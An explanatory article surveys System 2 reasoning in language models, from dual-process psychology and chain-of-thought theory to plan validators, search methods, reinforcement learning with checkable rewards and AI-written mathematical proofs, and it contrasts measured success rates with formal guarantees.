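# System 2 reasoning built on language models, with and without formal guarantees

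## System 2 thinking, next-token prediction and what a guarantee is

A language model is a program that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers train it to predict the next token in very large amounts of existing text. This training does not require deliberation in the ordinary sense of trying an idea, noticing that it fails and trying another. Since the early 2020s, researchers have tried to add deliberation by getting models to write out intermediate steps, searching through many candidate answers, and further training models with rewards for correct answers. They usually call the goal "System 2" reasoning, a term from psychology.

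The resulting systems solve hard problems, but nothing in their design ensures that a particular answer is correct. Researchers disagree about how to address this. Some think deliberation learned in training is enough. Others think a separate checking program that never passes a wrong answer should decide which answers to accept. Still others want a proof that the whole system is safe. To follow the disagreement, readers need to know what "System 2" means, what a next-token predictor can compute, and what people mean by a guarantee.

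### Fast and slow thinking in people

*Of 2 Minds*, an excerpt from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's 2011 book *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, describes two modes of thinking. System 1 works automatically, quickly and with little effort, while System 2 directs attention to mental work that needs it. The answer to 2 + 2 comes to mind whether one wants it or not. With 17 × 24, most people know at first only that it is a multiplication and that 123 can't be right. To reach 408, they have to recall the method they learned in school, hold intermediate results in memory and go through the steps in order. Kahneman takes the labels from the psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West, and warns that the two systems are a way of describing behaviour, so saying "System 2 calculates products" does not explain how anyone calculates a product.

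Stanovich later gave up the labels System 1 and System 2. In *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition*, Evans and Stanovich (2013) object that the labels suggest each kind of thinking comes from a single brain system, when many different systems may produce fast responses. They prefer the older terms Type 1 and Type 2 processing. Type 1 processing runs by itself and does not need working memory, the small store in which people hold what they are currently thinking about. Type 2 processing does need working memory, and it supports hypothetical thinking, which is reasoning about a supposition while keeping it separate from what one actually believes. The other features often listed (fast or slow, parallel or serial, unconscious or conscious) typically accompany one type or the other but do not define it. Evans and Stanovich also call it a fallacy to believe that Type 1 processing causes all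 errors and that Type 2 processing always gives the correct response.

Melnikoff and Bargh (2018), in *The Mythical Number Two*, relay the charge that the whole scheme lacks empirical support, contradicts well-established findings and is internally incoherent. Part of this already had an answer, since Evans and Stanovich do not claim that all the listed attributes go together. A narrower criticism is harder to answer. Suppose that drawing a red marble wins a prize, and that people can draw from a small tray of 10 marbles, one of them red, or a large tray of 100, nine of them red. Many people pick the large tray, though it gives them a 9% chance instead of 10%. On the standard account, intuition supplies the wrong answer and only deliberation can supply the right one. De Neys (2023), in *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, reviews the evidence from logical, moral and prosocial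 reasoning and finds no solid reason to think that intuition cannot produce the answers credited to deliberation. De Neys adds that the leading theories fail to explain how a reasoner switches from one mode to the other. If only deliberation can produce the competing answer, it is unclear what would prompt anyone to start deliberating.

### How the terms reached AI

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio brought the distinction to a large machine-learning audience in the 2019 lecture *From System 1 Deep Learning to System 2 Deep Learning*. One slide put "Current DL" (deep learning) under System 1 and "Future DL" under System 2. Bengio treated perception as the typical System 1 task, and listed reasoning, planning, understanding causes, and generalising systematically to new combinations of familiar things under System 2.

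In *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition*, Goyal and Bengio (2020) described System 1 and System 2 in computational terms. System 1 computation is highly parallel and can finish in about a tenth of a second. System 2 computation is sequential and usually takes seconds because, according to the theory of consciousness they draw on, only a few items at a time can pass through a bottleneck shared by the whole brain. They also noted that planning depends on both, since System 1 has to suggest candidate solutions when there may be far too many to examine one by one. Many later AI designs similarly combine a fast component that proposes candidates with a slower process that selects among them. Goyal and Bengio expected that more data and computing power would not be enough without new built-in assumptions about how to learn.

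There is no settled way to apply the labels "System 1" and "System 2" to language models. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, calls them "quintessential System 2 machines" because they generate text step by step, and reserves "System 1" for models that return a decision in one or a few passes. Bengio had classed all the deep learning of 2019 as System 1. Both usages make sense, because predicting a single token looks like System 1, while a long chain of such predictions can look like System 2.

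System 2 deliberation here means slow, step-by-step reasoning that considers alternatives and rejects some of them, and a System 1 response is a fast answer given without it. These terms describe kinds of computation and imply nothing about whether a machine has a mind, is conscious or feels effort. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026), a study of AI agents that operate computer interfaces, similarly describes the parallel with human thought as "functional rather than mechanistic" and limits it to inputs and outputs. The switch between System 1 and System 2, which puzzles psychologists, is less mysterious in these systems because developers can set a model's reasoning effort anywhere from none to high.

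### One token at a time

During training, a language model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the token which actually came next becomes more probable. To generate text, the computer runs the model on the text so far, picks a likely next token, appends it and runs the model again. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, write this loop as

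f⁰(x) = x,  fᵏ⁺¹(x) = fᵏ(x) · f(fᵏ(x)),

where x is the input, f is the model's choice of next token and the dot means "append".

Most language models are transformers, a kind of neural network with a fixed stack of layers. Producing one token takes one trip through the stack, called a forward pass. A model with 80 layers uses all 80 whether it is continuing "bread and" or giving the result of a long calculation. A longer text makes each layer do somewhat more work in parallel, but it adds no layers, so the number of operations a pass can do in sequence stays the same however hard the question is. Between passes, only the text changes. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that when a model writes "aha" in the middle of an answer, the next pass differs from the one before only in having that extra token to read.

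A model that must answer immediately is therefore poorly suited to problems with many dependent steps. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) describes a 2021 experiment on GSM8K, a set of math word problems. When researchers trained a six-billion-parameter model to answer without intermediate steps, its accuracy dropped from 20.6% to 5.2%.

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, found that a large model would write intermediate steps without extra training when they put eight worked examples, each with its reasoning spelled out, before the question. In one illustration, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. With examples that gave only answers, the model answered 27. With worked examples, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9. On GSM8K, this chain-of-thought prompting more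 than doubled the scores of the largest GPT and PaLM models of the time. It made little difference on one-step problems, and smaller models wrote fluent but illogical chains that lowered their scores.

Wei and colleagues also tried to find out what caused the improvement. In one variant, the model wrote a row of dots before answering, one for each character in the equation it needed. In another, it wrote the reasoning after the answer. Neither did much better than ordinary prompting, so extra tokens alone were evidently not the cause. A likely explanation is that the "3" in the apple problem can carry an intermediate result into the next pass, while a dot cannot, because it is the same token whatever the model has just computed.

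Complexity theory, which sorts problems by the resources needed to solve them, makes the gain more exact. Earlier work had shown that a transformer answering at once can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰, roughly those that a circuit of fixed depth can handle however long the input grows. Under standard conjectures this excludes some simple-looking tasks, such as deciding whether a route leads from one point to another in a network of one-way links. Merrill and Sabharwal ask what changes when the transformer may first write t(n) tokens, where n is the length of the input:

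- If t(n) grows like the logarithm of n, very little changes, and the network problem stays out of reach.
- If it grows in proportion to n, the transformer can simulate any finite-state machine, a device that reads symbols in order and remembers which of finitely many states it is in.
- If it grows like n², the transformer can solve the network problem.
- If t(n) may be any polynomial in n, the transformer can solve exactly the problems in P, the class that ordinary computers can solve in polynomial time.

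In the central construction of *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), each token the transformer writes stands for one step of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. The transformer has nowhere to store the machine's unlimited tape, so the tokens encode the history of the computation.

Experiments fit the theory fairly well. In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested tasks that are hard to do in parallel, such as finding the combined effect of a series of shuffles. Written steps greatly improved accuracy, especially in transformers with few layers. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* found no benefit on tasks within TC⁰. Transformers can also gain sequential steps without writing them out. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) examines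 "looped" transformers, which run the same layers repeatedly before they produce any text.

These theorems all concern what some transformer could compute with ideal internal numbers and a somewhat idealised design. They do not show that training finds those numbers, and a real model's steps can be wrong. Wei and colleagues read 50 chains that led one model to wrong answers on GSM8K and found major errors of understanding or coherence in 54% of them. Of 50 chains that led to right answers, two did so by coincidence. Developers later trained models to write much longer chains, which produced today's reasoning models. More steps let a model reach more answers, but ruling out wrong ones requires something else.

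### A plan that a program can check

Planning is a simple example of a task where a program can determine whether an answer is right. The standard formal language for planning problems is PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. A PDDL description gives the initial state, the goal and the available actions. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before it can occur, and effects, the facts it makes true or false.

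The best-known practice domain is Blocksworld: some blocks, a table and a robot hand that holds one block at a time. The hand can pick a block up from the table, put it down on the table, stack it on another block or unstack it from one. In PDDL, stacking looks like this:

```
(:action stack
  :parameters (?x ?y)
  :precondition (and (holding ?x) (clear ?y))
  :effect (and (on ?x ?y) (clear ?x) (handempty)
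               (not (holding ?x)) (not (clear ?y))))
```

To stack x on y, the hand must be holding x, and y must be clear, meaning nothing is on top of it. Afterwards x is on y, x is clear, the hand is empty and y is no longer clear.

Take three blocks. C is on A, and A and B are on the table. The goal is to have A on B and B on C. Six actions achieve it:

| Step | Action | Preconditions | State afterwards |
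|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unstack C from A | C on A; C clear; hand empty | Holding C; A and B on table, both clear |
| 2 | Put down C | Holding C | A, B and C on table, all clear; hand empty |
| 3 | Pick up B | B on table; B clear; hand empty | Holding B; A and C on table, both clear |
| 4 | Stack B on C | Holding B; C clear | B on C; A and C on table; A and B clear; hand empty |
| 5 | Pick up A | A on table; A clear; hand empty | Holding A; B on C; C on table; B clear |
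| 6 | Stack A on B | Holding A; B clear | A on B; B on C; C on table; A clear; hand empty |

A plan validator is a program that fills in this table. It starts from the list of facts in the initial state. For each action, it checks that the preconditions are in the list, removes the facts the action makes false and adds those it makes true. After the last action, it checks that the goal facts are in the list. It doesn't have to search through alternative actions, so checking a plan is much easier than finding one.

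Now consider a shorter proposal: pick up B, stack B on C, pick up A, stack A on B. It reads well and stacks the blocks in the right order, but it is invalid. The validator accepts the first two actions, which leave B on C, C on A and A on the table. The third action requires A to be clear, a fact missing from the list because C is still on A. The validator therefore rejects the plan at step 3 and can report which precondition failed.

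### Soundness, completeness and four things called guarantees

A planning algorithm is sound if every plan it returns is valid, and complete if it finds a plan whenever one exists. When all actions count equally, it is optimal if no valid plan is shorter than the one it returns. The six-action plan is optimal because all three blocks have to move, and each move takes one action to lift the block and another to set it down. A plan that moves C onto B before moving it to the table would take eight actions. The validator would accept that plan too, since it only checks validity and the goal doesn't limit the plan's length.

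An algorithm can have one of these properties without the others. For example, a program that always gives up is sound, because it never returns a bad plan, but it is useless. In a generate-and-test design, where one component proposes answers and a verifier keeps those that pass, a sound verifier makes the whole system sound, however poor the proposals are. Completeness also depends on the proposer, because the verifier can only accept answers that have been proposed. *Thought of Search*, a paper on planning with language models, argues that recent methods in that field have abandoned both soundness and completeness.

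A system's "guarantee" may mean any of four things. One is a proof about a single output. The validator's run through the six actions is such a proof, and so is a mathematical proof that passes the checker in Lean, a language for writing machine-checkable mathematics. The validator's proof holds whether the plan came from a language model, a person or a random process. But it covers only that plan, relies on the validator working correctly, and concerns the PDDL description, not the physical blocks. If someone has glued block C to block A, the plan will fail when carried out, even though it is valid under that description.

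A guarantee can also be a property of an algorithm on all inputs. Breadth-first search examines every state reachable in one action, then every state reachable in two, and so on until it reaches the goal. We can prove before running it that it is sound, complete and optimal on every Blocksworld problem. But the number of states it may have to examine grows rapidly, from 13 with three blocks to about 59 million with ten.

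Other algorithms have a bound on the probability of error. The Miller–Rabin test, which checks whether a large number is prime, makes random choices. A non-prime number passes each round with probability at most 1/4, so it passes ten independent rounds with probability at most 4⁻¹⁰, which is less than one in a million. The bound holds for every number because the randomness comes from the test itself.

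The fourth thing is a measured success rate, which is not a guarantee. Suppose that a model solves 600 Blocksworld problems out of 600. If its true error rate were ε, the chance of this result would be (1 − ε)⁶⁰⁰, which falls below 5% once ε exceeds about 0.5%. We can therefore be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 0.5%, but only for problems drawn at random from the same source as the 600. The calculation gives no bound for taller towers or unfamiliar wording. *Thought of Search* makes both kinds of claim. In its method, a language model writes the code for a search program. The paper reports that this program solved entire datasets with 100% accuracy, which is a measurement. It also says that the approach can preserve soundness and completeness. To establish these properties for a given program, someone has to show that its code is correct, because solving test problems cannot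 establish them, however many are solved.

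## The view that deliberation can be learned

Some AI researchers think a language model can learn to deliberate in training, and that it then needs neither a separate search program nor a formal checker. They expect models to work as mathematicians did for centuries. Mathematicians tried ideas, gave up on the ones that failed and let colleagues read the result, and their work was reliable without any proof that their own thinking was sound.

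Sébastien Bubeck, a mathematician at OpenAI, defends this position in Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026). The interviewer asked whether an OpenAI model had outside help, such as the proof checker Lean, when it solved a famous open problem. Bubeck answered that "the model is reasoning like a human would", and that people don't use Lean when they reason. He also thinks discussing what the models can do is more productive than explaining away their successes.

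Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher who worked on the company's first reasoning model, came to the subject through poker. In a 2024 talk, Brown recalled that letting a poker program search for about 20 seconds per hand had helped as much as making the model 100,000 times larger. People had written that program's search algorithm. A newer and more ambitious idea is that a language model can learn to search on its own.

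Xiang, Snell and colleagues (2025) argue for this view at length in *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs*. They give two reasons to put the search inside the model. The first is efficiency, because a model with its earlier attempts in its context can avoid repeating them. The second is that further training might improve the search method itself, and perhaps find ways of reasoning that nobody has programmed. They present the second reason as a possibility and judge the evidence for it cautiously.

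### Search around a model

The simplest kind of search is to ask the same question many times and take a vote. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) introduced this method. A model writes several chains of thought for one question, choosing tokens with some randomness so that the chains differ. A program then discards the chains and returns the most common final answer. The method beat a single chain on every task and all four language models in the study, and it required no extra training.

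Voting works when the right answer comes up more often than any single wrong answer. Suppose a model gets a question right 40% of the time, and no single wrong answer comes up more than 10% of the time. One attempt will probably fail, but a vote over 100 attempts will almost certainly succeed. If instead the right answer comes up 30% of the time and one wrong answer comes up 45% of the time, adding attempts makes the vote more likely to be wrong.

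Self-consistency, which takes a majority vote over a language model's answers, has no guarantee, not even a bound on the probability of error like that of the Miller–Rabin primality test. Nobody knows a limit on how often the model's attempts go wrong, and all the attempts are subject to the same systematic errors. Voting also needs answers that a program can compare, so it suits numbers better than essays or proofs.

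Another weakness of voting is that each chain must continue from its own first step, even if that step was a mistake. In the Game of 24, for example, a player must combine four numbers with ordinary arithmetic to make 24, using each number once. With 4, 9, 10 and 13, one solution is (13 − 9) × (10 − 4). A player who starts with 4 + 9 = 13 has 10, 13 and 13 left, and no combination of those makes 24. In *Tree of Thoughts*, Yao, Yu and colleagues (2023) found that about 60% of the chains GPT-4 wrote for this game had already failed after the first step.

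Their remedy, also history by now, was a search program that calls the model at each step:

1. **Propose.** The program gives the model the numbers that remain and asks for possible next steps. For the game above, one proposal is 13 − 9 = 4, which leaves 4, 4 and 10.
2. **Score.** The program asks the model whether 24 is still within reach, with "sure", "maybe" and "impossible" as the choices. It asks three times for each candidate. The model can try a few combinations or rely on rough size. For instance, 1, 2 and 3 are too small to make 24.
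3. **Prune.** The program keeps the best few candidates, at most five, and drops the others. After three rounds, one number remains on each surviving branch.

Yao and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 100 fairly hard games:

| Method | Games solved |
|---|---|
| Answer at once | 7.3% |
| One chain of thought | 4% |
| Majority vote over 100 chains | 9% |
| Up to ten revisions, with word each time of whether the equation was right | 27% |
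| Best of 100 chains, with a perfect judge to pick it | 49% |
| Tree search, keeping one candidate per step | 45% |
| Tree search, keeping five candidates per step | 74% |

In 49% of the games, at least one of the hundred chains contained a correct solution, but voting found one in only 9%. Xiang and colleagues measured a similar gap on MATH, a set of competition problems. Their eight-billion-parameter model got about 40% of the problems right with a single answer, while at least one of 64 attempts was right on close to 85%. They infer that for many problems it is easier to recognise a good answer than to produce one. If so, a model that learned to recognise its own good attempts would improve a great deal.

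Tree of Thoughts is not complete, because the model may wrongly label a position impossible and the program then discards the only route to a solution. It is also not sound, because the model can write a wrong final equation. The researchers checked every final equation, but only to score the results. If the system had run that check itself and rejected failures, it would have been sound but still incomplete. This game hardly needs a language model, since an ordinary program can try every combination of the four numbers almost instantly. The experiment is informative because many similar problems have no such program.

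Search run outside the model is also expensive. Xiang and colleagues built search trees for a single hard math problem with Gemini 1.5 Pro, which had solved it in 8 of 128 direct attempts. One tree could use 20 million tokens, cost about $100 and take half an hour.

### Search inside the model

According to Xiang and colleagues, language models don't search without prompting because of the text they learn from. They illustrate this with the "windmill" problem from the 2011 International Mathematical Olympiad. The problem starts with a finite set of points in the plane, no three on one line. A line through one of the points turns clockwise until it meets another point, which becomes the new pivot, and so on forever. The question is whether one can choose the starting point and line so that every point serves as the pivot infinitely often.

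The answer is yes, and the proof is short. It starts with a line that has about half of the points on each side, and the line keeps this balance as it turns. It eventually becomes parallel to a balanced line through any other given point, and since both lines split the points in the same way, they must be the same line. The proof needs no advanced mathematics, yet only a handful of the more than 600 contestants found it. Standard approaches, such as starting from the outermost points, fail, and the first step looks arbitrary to anyone who doesn't already know how the proof ends.

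The published solution leaves out the hours of failed attempts. Xiang and colleagues write the full process as

q → z₁ → … → z_K → (s₁, …, s_n, a),

where q is the question, the z's are the explorations that led to the solution, the s's are the steps in the published solution and a is the answer. Training text usually contains only q, the s's and a. A model that learns from it must therefore jump from the question to the first line of a polished proof, and this jump can be as hard as giving the answer to a long calculation without any working. Xiang and colleagues call the missing part the Meta Chain-of-Thought, or Meta-CoT. They want models to write it out.

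Two studies from 2024 had already tried this on puzzles, with small models that learned nothing else. The first, *Beyond A\** (Lehnert, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024), used A\*, a standard algorithm for finding shortest routes. A\* keeps a list of places it could explore next and picks the one with the lowest total of distance travelled so far and estimated distance remaining. The study recorded each of these operations as a few tokens. In a maze, for example, "create 0 1 c1 c2" means that the square at (0, 1) joins the list, that reaching it takes 1 step and that an estimated 2 remain. The study trained one set of transformers to write the whole record followed by the plan, and another to write only the plan.

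The search records were often thousands of tokens long, but they helped, especially when training examples were scarce. The researchers then tested Sokoban, a puzzle in which a worker pushes boxes onto docks and one bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable. They had the trained model write 32 records for each training puzzle, kept the shortest one that ended in an optimal plan, and trained the model further on these. After three rounds, the model, called Searchformer, found optimal plans for 93.7% of 200 new puzzles. It used on average 26.8% fewer search steps on those puzzles than the A* program it had learned to imitate. The gain in accuracy was more modest. A model of the same size that wrote only plans found optimal ones for 86.8% of the puzzles, and one about 17 times larger did so for 92.2%.

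In *Stream of Search (SoS)*, Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model could learn from searches that went badly. They used Countdown, a version of the Game of 24 in which the target varies. Twelve simple search programs produced 500,000 records, including dead ends and returns to earlier positions, and only about 57% of the records reached the target. They trained one model on these records and an identical one on 500,000 correct solutions without the search steps. On new problems, the model trained on the search records solved 51.27%, while the other solved 25.73%. The first model had seen far fewer correct solutions, so its advantage must have come from the record of the search.

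That is good evidence for the Meta-CoT argument, at least on puzzles. It also shows that a model can learn to write what an algorithm would write without inheriting the algorithm's guarantee. A* always finds a shortest plan when one exists, provided that its estimates never exceed the true remaining distance. Searchformer, which learned from A*, fails to find a shortest plan in about one puzzle in sixteen. Gandhi and colleagues' model made about two arithmetic errors per search and solved slightly fewer problems than the search programs did on average. Lehnert and colleagues acknowledge that simple conventional solvers handle their puzzles easily, and that search records can grow exponentially with the length of the plan.

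Deliberation was harder to teach for ordinary mathematics than for puzzles, and models apparently picked up its style without much of the benefit. Xiang and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter model on sequences of wrong solutions followed by a right one. It learned to make more attempts on harder problems, from an average of 2.45 on the easiest level to 5.84 on the hardest, but its accuracy rose by only 2%. The researchers also prompted existing models to reflect, backtrack and verify. About a quarter of one model's solutions then included an admission of a mistake or doubt, up from almost none. Accuracy did not reliably improve, and answers that followed such an admission were more likely to be wrong.

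### Rewarding correct answers

OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, was the first widely used reasoning model. OpenAI said it had used reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to teach the model to think before answering, but did not publish the details. Xiang and colleagues looked for clues in results on a benchmark of competition problems. On the easiest problems, o1 models wrote about as much as the human solutions. On harder ones they wrote far more, and their lead over other models generally grew. In the few traces OpenAI had published, the model also returned to earlier points and repeated steps, as in a record of a tree search. Xiang and colleagues guessed that OpenAI had trained the model on examples of search before the reinforcement learning. They thought it unlikely that reinforcement learning alone could produce such behaviour in the models of the time.

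In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek published evidence that deliberation can be learned. It created R1-Zero by taking a model that had learned only to predict text and applying reinforcement learning without worked examples of reasoning. The model's score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to over 70%. Its reasoning traces grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, although DeepSeek did not reward length, and the model began to re-examine its earlier steps. Because R1-Zero's traces were hard to read and mixed languages, DeepSeek used some worked examples when it trained the public version, R1.

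The method behind R1-Zero is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. It requires questions whose answers a program can check, such as math problems with a known numerical answer or programming tasks with tests. The model writes an answer, the program checks it, and the training procedure makes successful outputs more likely. DeepSeek's variant compares several answers to the same question. Each answer gets a reward r, usually 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and the procedure computes

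A = (r − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of the rewards in the group.

It then raises the probability of every token in answers with a positive A and lowers it for every token in answers with a negative A, in proportion to the size of A. Further terms limit the size of each update and how far the model drifts from where it started.

Suppose the question is 17 × 24 and the model writes eight answers, two of which end in 408. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The two right answers get A = (1 − 0.25)/0.43, or about +1.7, and the six wrong ones get about −0.6, so a rare success is strongly reinforced. Later in training, seven of the eight answers might be right. Each of those gets only about +0.4, while the single wrong one gets about −2.6. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing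 from the question. The model must therefore already solve a problem occasionally before this method can make it better at that problem.

Training rewarded R1-Zero for a correct final answer and for putting its reasoning and answer in the required places, but not for the quality of the reasoning. For example, a trace for 17 × 24 might contain the steps 17 × 20 = 350, 17 × 4 = 58 and 350 + 58 = 408. Both products are wrong, but the errors cancel, so the trace gets full reward and every token in it becomes more probable. A trace with correct working and a slip in the last line gets no reward for its answer.

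Xiang and colleagues describe two cases in which a model's final output omitted or contradicted part of its reasoning trace. In the math example OpenAI published with o1, the final answer is right, but the written solution assumes without proof that a polynomial has a particular form, which the model had justified in its trace. They estimate that the solution would earn 5 of 7 points in a competition. In the other case, a preview version of R1 reached the correct answer, 448, in its trace but gave 1792 as its final answer.

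Checkable rewards also limit what a model can practise on. When Xiang and colleagues assembled a training set of math problems for this purpose, they removed all proof problems, because a program cannot easily grade a proof. They also removed multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions, which a model can get right by guessing. About half of the nearly 1.5 million problems remained.

The checking program may be sound, but it runs only during training, where it has the answer key. When someone later asks the model a new question, nothing checks the answer, so users have a measured success rate on earlier problems rather than a guarantee.

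### New abilities or likelier ones

A model has to succeed sometimes before reinforcement learning can improve it, so critics suspect that the training only makes the model succeed more often on problems it could already solve. Researchers test this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is right.

An example shows how the measure can separate the two possibilities. Suppose a model solves problem A in 5% of attempts and problem B in 1%, and training raises A to 80% but reduces B to zero. With one attempt per problem, the average success rate rises from 3% to 40%. With 100 attempts per problem, the original model solves A 99% of the time and B 63% of the time, an average of 81%. The trained model almost always solves A and never solves B, an average of 50%. Training therefore makes the model much better for someone who makes one attempt, but worse for someone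 who can make 100 and recognise a right answer.

Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, found that trained models solved more problems than their base models when given few attempts per problem, but the base models caught up and overtook them when given many. Xiang and colleagues found hints of the same pattern in an earlier programming experiment. Reinforcement learning raised a 70-billion-parameter model's score from 27.5% to 40.1%, but with 100 attempts per problem its lead over the original model was only about 5%, and the original was still improving with more attempts.

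There is evidence on the other side too. After Gandhi and colleagues trained their Countdown model further on its own successes, it solved 36% of the previously unsolved problems. These included some that none of the twelve search programs could solve, though Xiang and colleagues note that the model solved at most about 4% of that hardest group, up from about 1%. In *ProRL* (2025), a group at Nvidia trained a model for much longer than usual, and the trained model solved some problems that the original never solved, however many attempts it had.

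At the start of 2025, Xiang and colleagues concluded that learned search clearly made models more efficient, but that the evidence for new kinds of reasoning was "weak". That was a fair reading of the experiments they had, but a theoretical result from the same year suggests that their conclusion may matter less than it seems.

Kim, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Metastable Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, treat reasoning as a random walk between statements. The statements form K clusters of roughly M statements each. Steps within a cluster are easy, like rearranging an equation. Steps between clusters are hard, like thinking of the right theorem to apply, and the model takes one only with a small probability of about ε when it has the chance. Leaving a cluster then takes about M/ε steps, because the walk is at an exit only about 1/M of the time and seldom takes it. Reaching a distant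 conclusion requires about K such departures, so the expected time is roughly

K × M / ε,

ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. With 10 clusters of 100 statements and an ε of one in a million, this comes to about a billion steps.

Kim and colleagues then prove what search, reinforcement learning and distillation each do to this number:

- **Search** finds the hard steps. Several random walks start from the same statement and map the cluster around it. They continue until each one leaves, and the program records the step by which it left. The whole search takes about as long as solving one problem without it.
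- **Reinforcement learning** rewards the recorded steps and so raises ε. If ε becomes ten times larger, the expected time becomes ten times shorter. The rest of the model barely changes.
- **Distillation**, which means training a smaller model on the larger one's output, can go further. The small model treats each cluster as a single point and needs only about K steps, however small ε was at first.

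They also prove a limit for models that must say something about their own arguments that depends on which steps were hard, such as what the key ideas were. A learner that sees only the finished argument and its immediate surroundings can't learn to do this in a reasonable amount of time. A rare but trivial step looks the same locally as a rare and important one, and only a wider search can distinguish them.

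In this model, reinforcement learning adds no abilities. It only makes some steps that were already possible more likely. But cutting the number of steps needed to solve a problem from a billion to a hundred million, or to ten, can turn it from impractical to easy. The critics may therefore be right about how reinforcement learning works and still underestimate what it can achieve.

The theorems' guarantees concern time and apply only to an idealised reasoner. Kim and colleagues assume that pretraining has taught the model exactly which steps are allowed and how likely each one is, so their reasoner can be slow but can't take an invalid step. Real models can take invalid steps, so the theorems don't guarantee that a real model's answer is correct.

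### Proofs in ordinary language

The best evidence that deliberation can be learned comes from mathematical proofs that no program checked. The International Mathematical Olympiad sets six problems over two days and asks for full proofs. In 2024, Google DeepMind reached the silver-medal standard with a system built around Lean, after people translated the problems into Lean's formal language. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each reached gold with models that read the problems and wrote their proofs in English, within the contestants' time limit. Each model solved five problems and scored 35 points out of 42. Former medallists graded OpenAI's proofs, and the competition's own coordinators graded Google's.

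Quanta Magazine recalls that even the AI critic Gary Marcus, writing with Ernest Davis, observed that successful scientists may list such a medal on their CVs for life. The result also weakened one doubt about training with checkable rewards, which was that a model trained only on final answers might never learn to write a valid argument. Between them, these models wrote ten complete proofs that satisfied expert graders. Neither company has published its full training method, so outsiders can't tell how much of this ability came from rewarding final answers and how much from some other way of grading proofs.

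Unlike Olympiad problems, which have known solutions and can be solved in a few hours, the planar unit distance problem had stayed open since Paul Erdős posed it in 1946. The problem is to find the largest number of pairs of points that can be exactly distance 1 apart among n points in the plane. Placing the points 1 apart in a row gives n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n. Erdős found that a grid of a carefully chosen scale gives about n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs for some constant C, with an exponent that approaches 1 as n grows. He conjectured that no arrangement could keep the exponent above 1 by a fixed amount. In 1984, three mathematicians proved that the number of pairs can't grow faster than n^(4/3). The blog Computational Complexity (2026) reports relatively little progress on either bound after that, although many papers addressed the problem. Erdős had offered a prize for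 settling the conjecture, and according to Smithsonian Magazine it eventually reached $500.

OpenAI (2026) announced in May that one of its internal models had disproved the conjecture. For infinitely many values of n, the model's proof gives arrangements of n points with at least n^(1 + δ) unit distances, where δ is a fixed positive number. The mathematician Will Sawin later showed that δ can be 0.014. Erdős's construction relies on the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form a + bi in which a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. The model replaced them with more complicated number systems that have more symmetries and so produce more pairs of points at distance 1. To show that suitable systems exist, it used results that algebraic number theorists knew well but that nobody had expected to be relevant to this problem.

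OpenAI describes the model as a general-purpose reasoning model. The company tried it on a collection of Erdős's problems without training it specifically for mathematics, building a search program around it or targeting this problem in particular. This is close to what the learned view predicts, with a long search inside a chain of thought and no formal checker.

Arul Shankar, a number theorist whom OpenAI quotes, credits current models with "original ingenious ideas". In Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, Bubeck says more cautiously that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new". The discovery lay in connecting existing tools to a problem in plane geometry. Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician who contributed to a companion paper on the proof, says in the same article that AI systems can try all the known methods and persist with unpromising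 ones for longer than people can without getting overwhelmed. Kim and colleagues similarly describe a reasoner that can wait for an unlikely step.

The planning researcher Subbarao Kambhampati doubts that the models reason in the way their traces suggest. He thinks they do something closer to "approximate retrieval" from their training data. The unit distance proof is consistent with this view, since its ingredients were in the literature. But if retrieval can assemble a proof that specialists missed for 80 years, then it includes much of what people normally call reasoning. The trace can't be used to settle the question, because OpenAI released only a rewritten summary of it.

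The proof shows that learned deliberation can produce a correct answer to a very hard question. But one success on a collection of problems does not establish a success rate, and the model could not guarantee that this output was right and others were wrong. Outside mathematicians read the argument and confirmed it before the announcement. Bubeck's comparison with human reasoning holds here too, because mathematicians also rely on colleagues to catch their mistakes. But this kind of review takes scarce experts a long time, and most answers that people get from reasoning models will never receive it.

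## The view that a sound verifier must decide

Outside mathematicians had to confirm that the unit distance proof was correct. In Blocksworld, a plan validator can check any plan in a fraction of a second. Some planning researchers conclude that wherever a sound verifier like this exists outside the language model, the model may propose any answer but only the verifier may accept one.

Two research groups have done much of the work on this idea. Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University puts the model in a loop with a verifier. Michael Katz and colleagues at IBM Research have the model write part of a search program, and an ordinary algorithm then does the planning.

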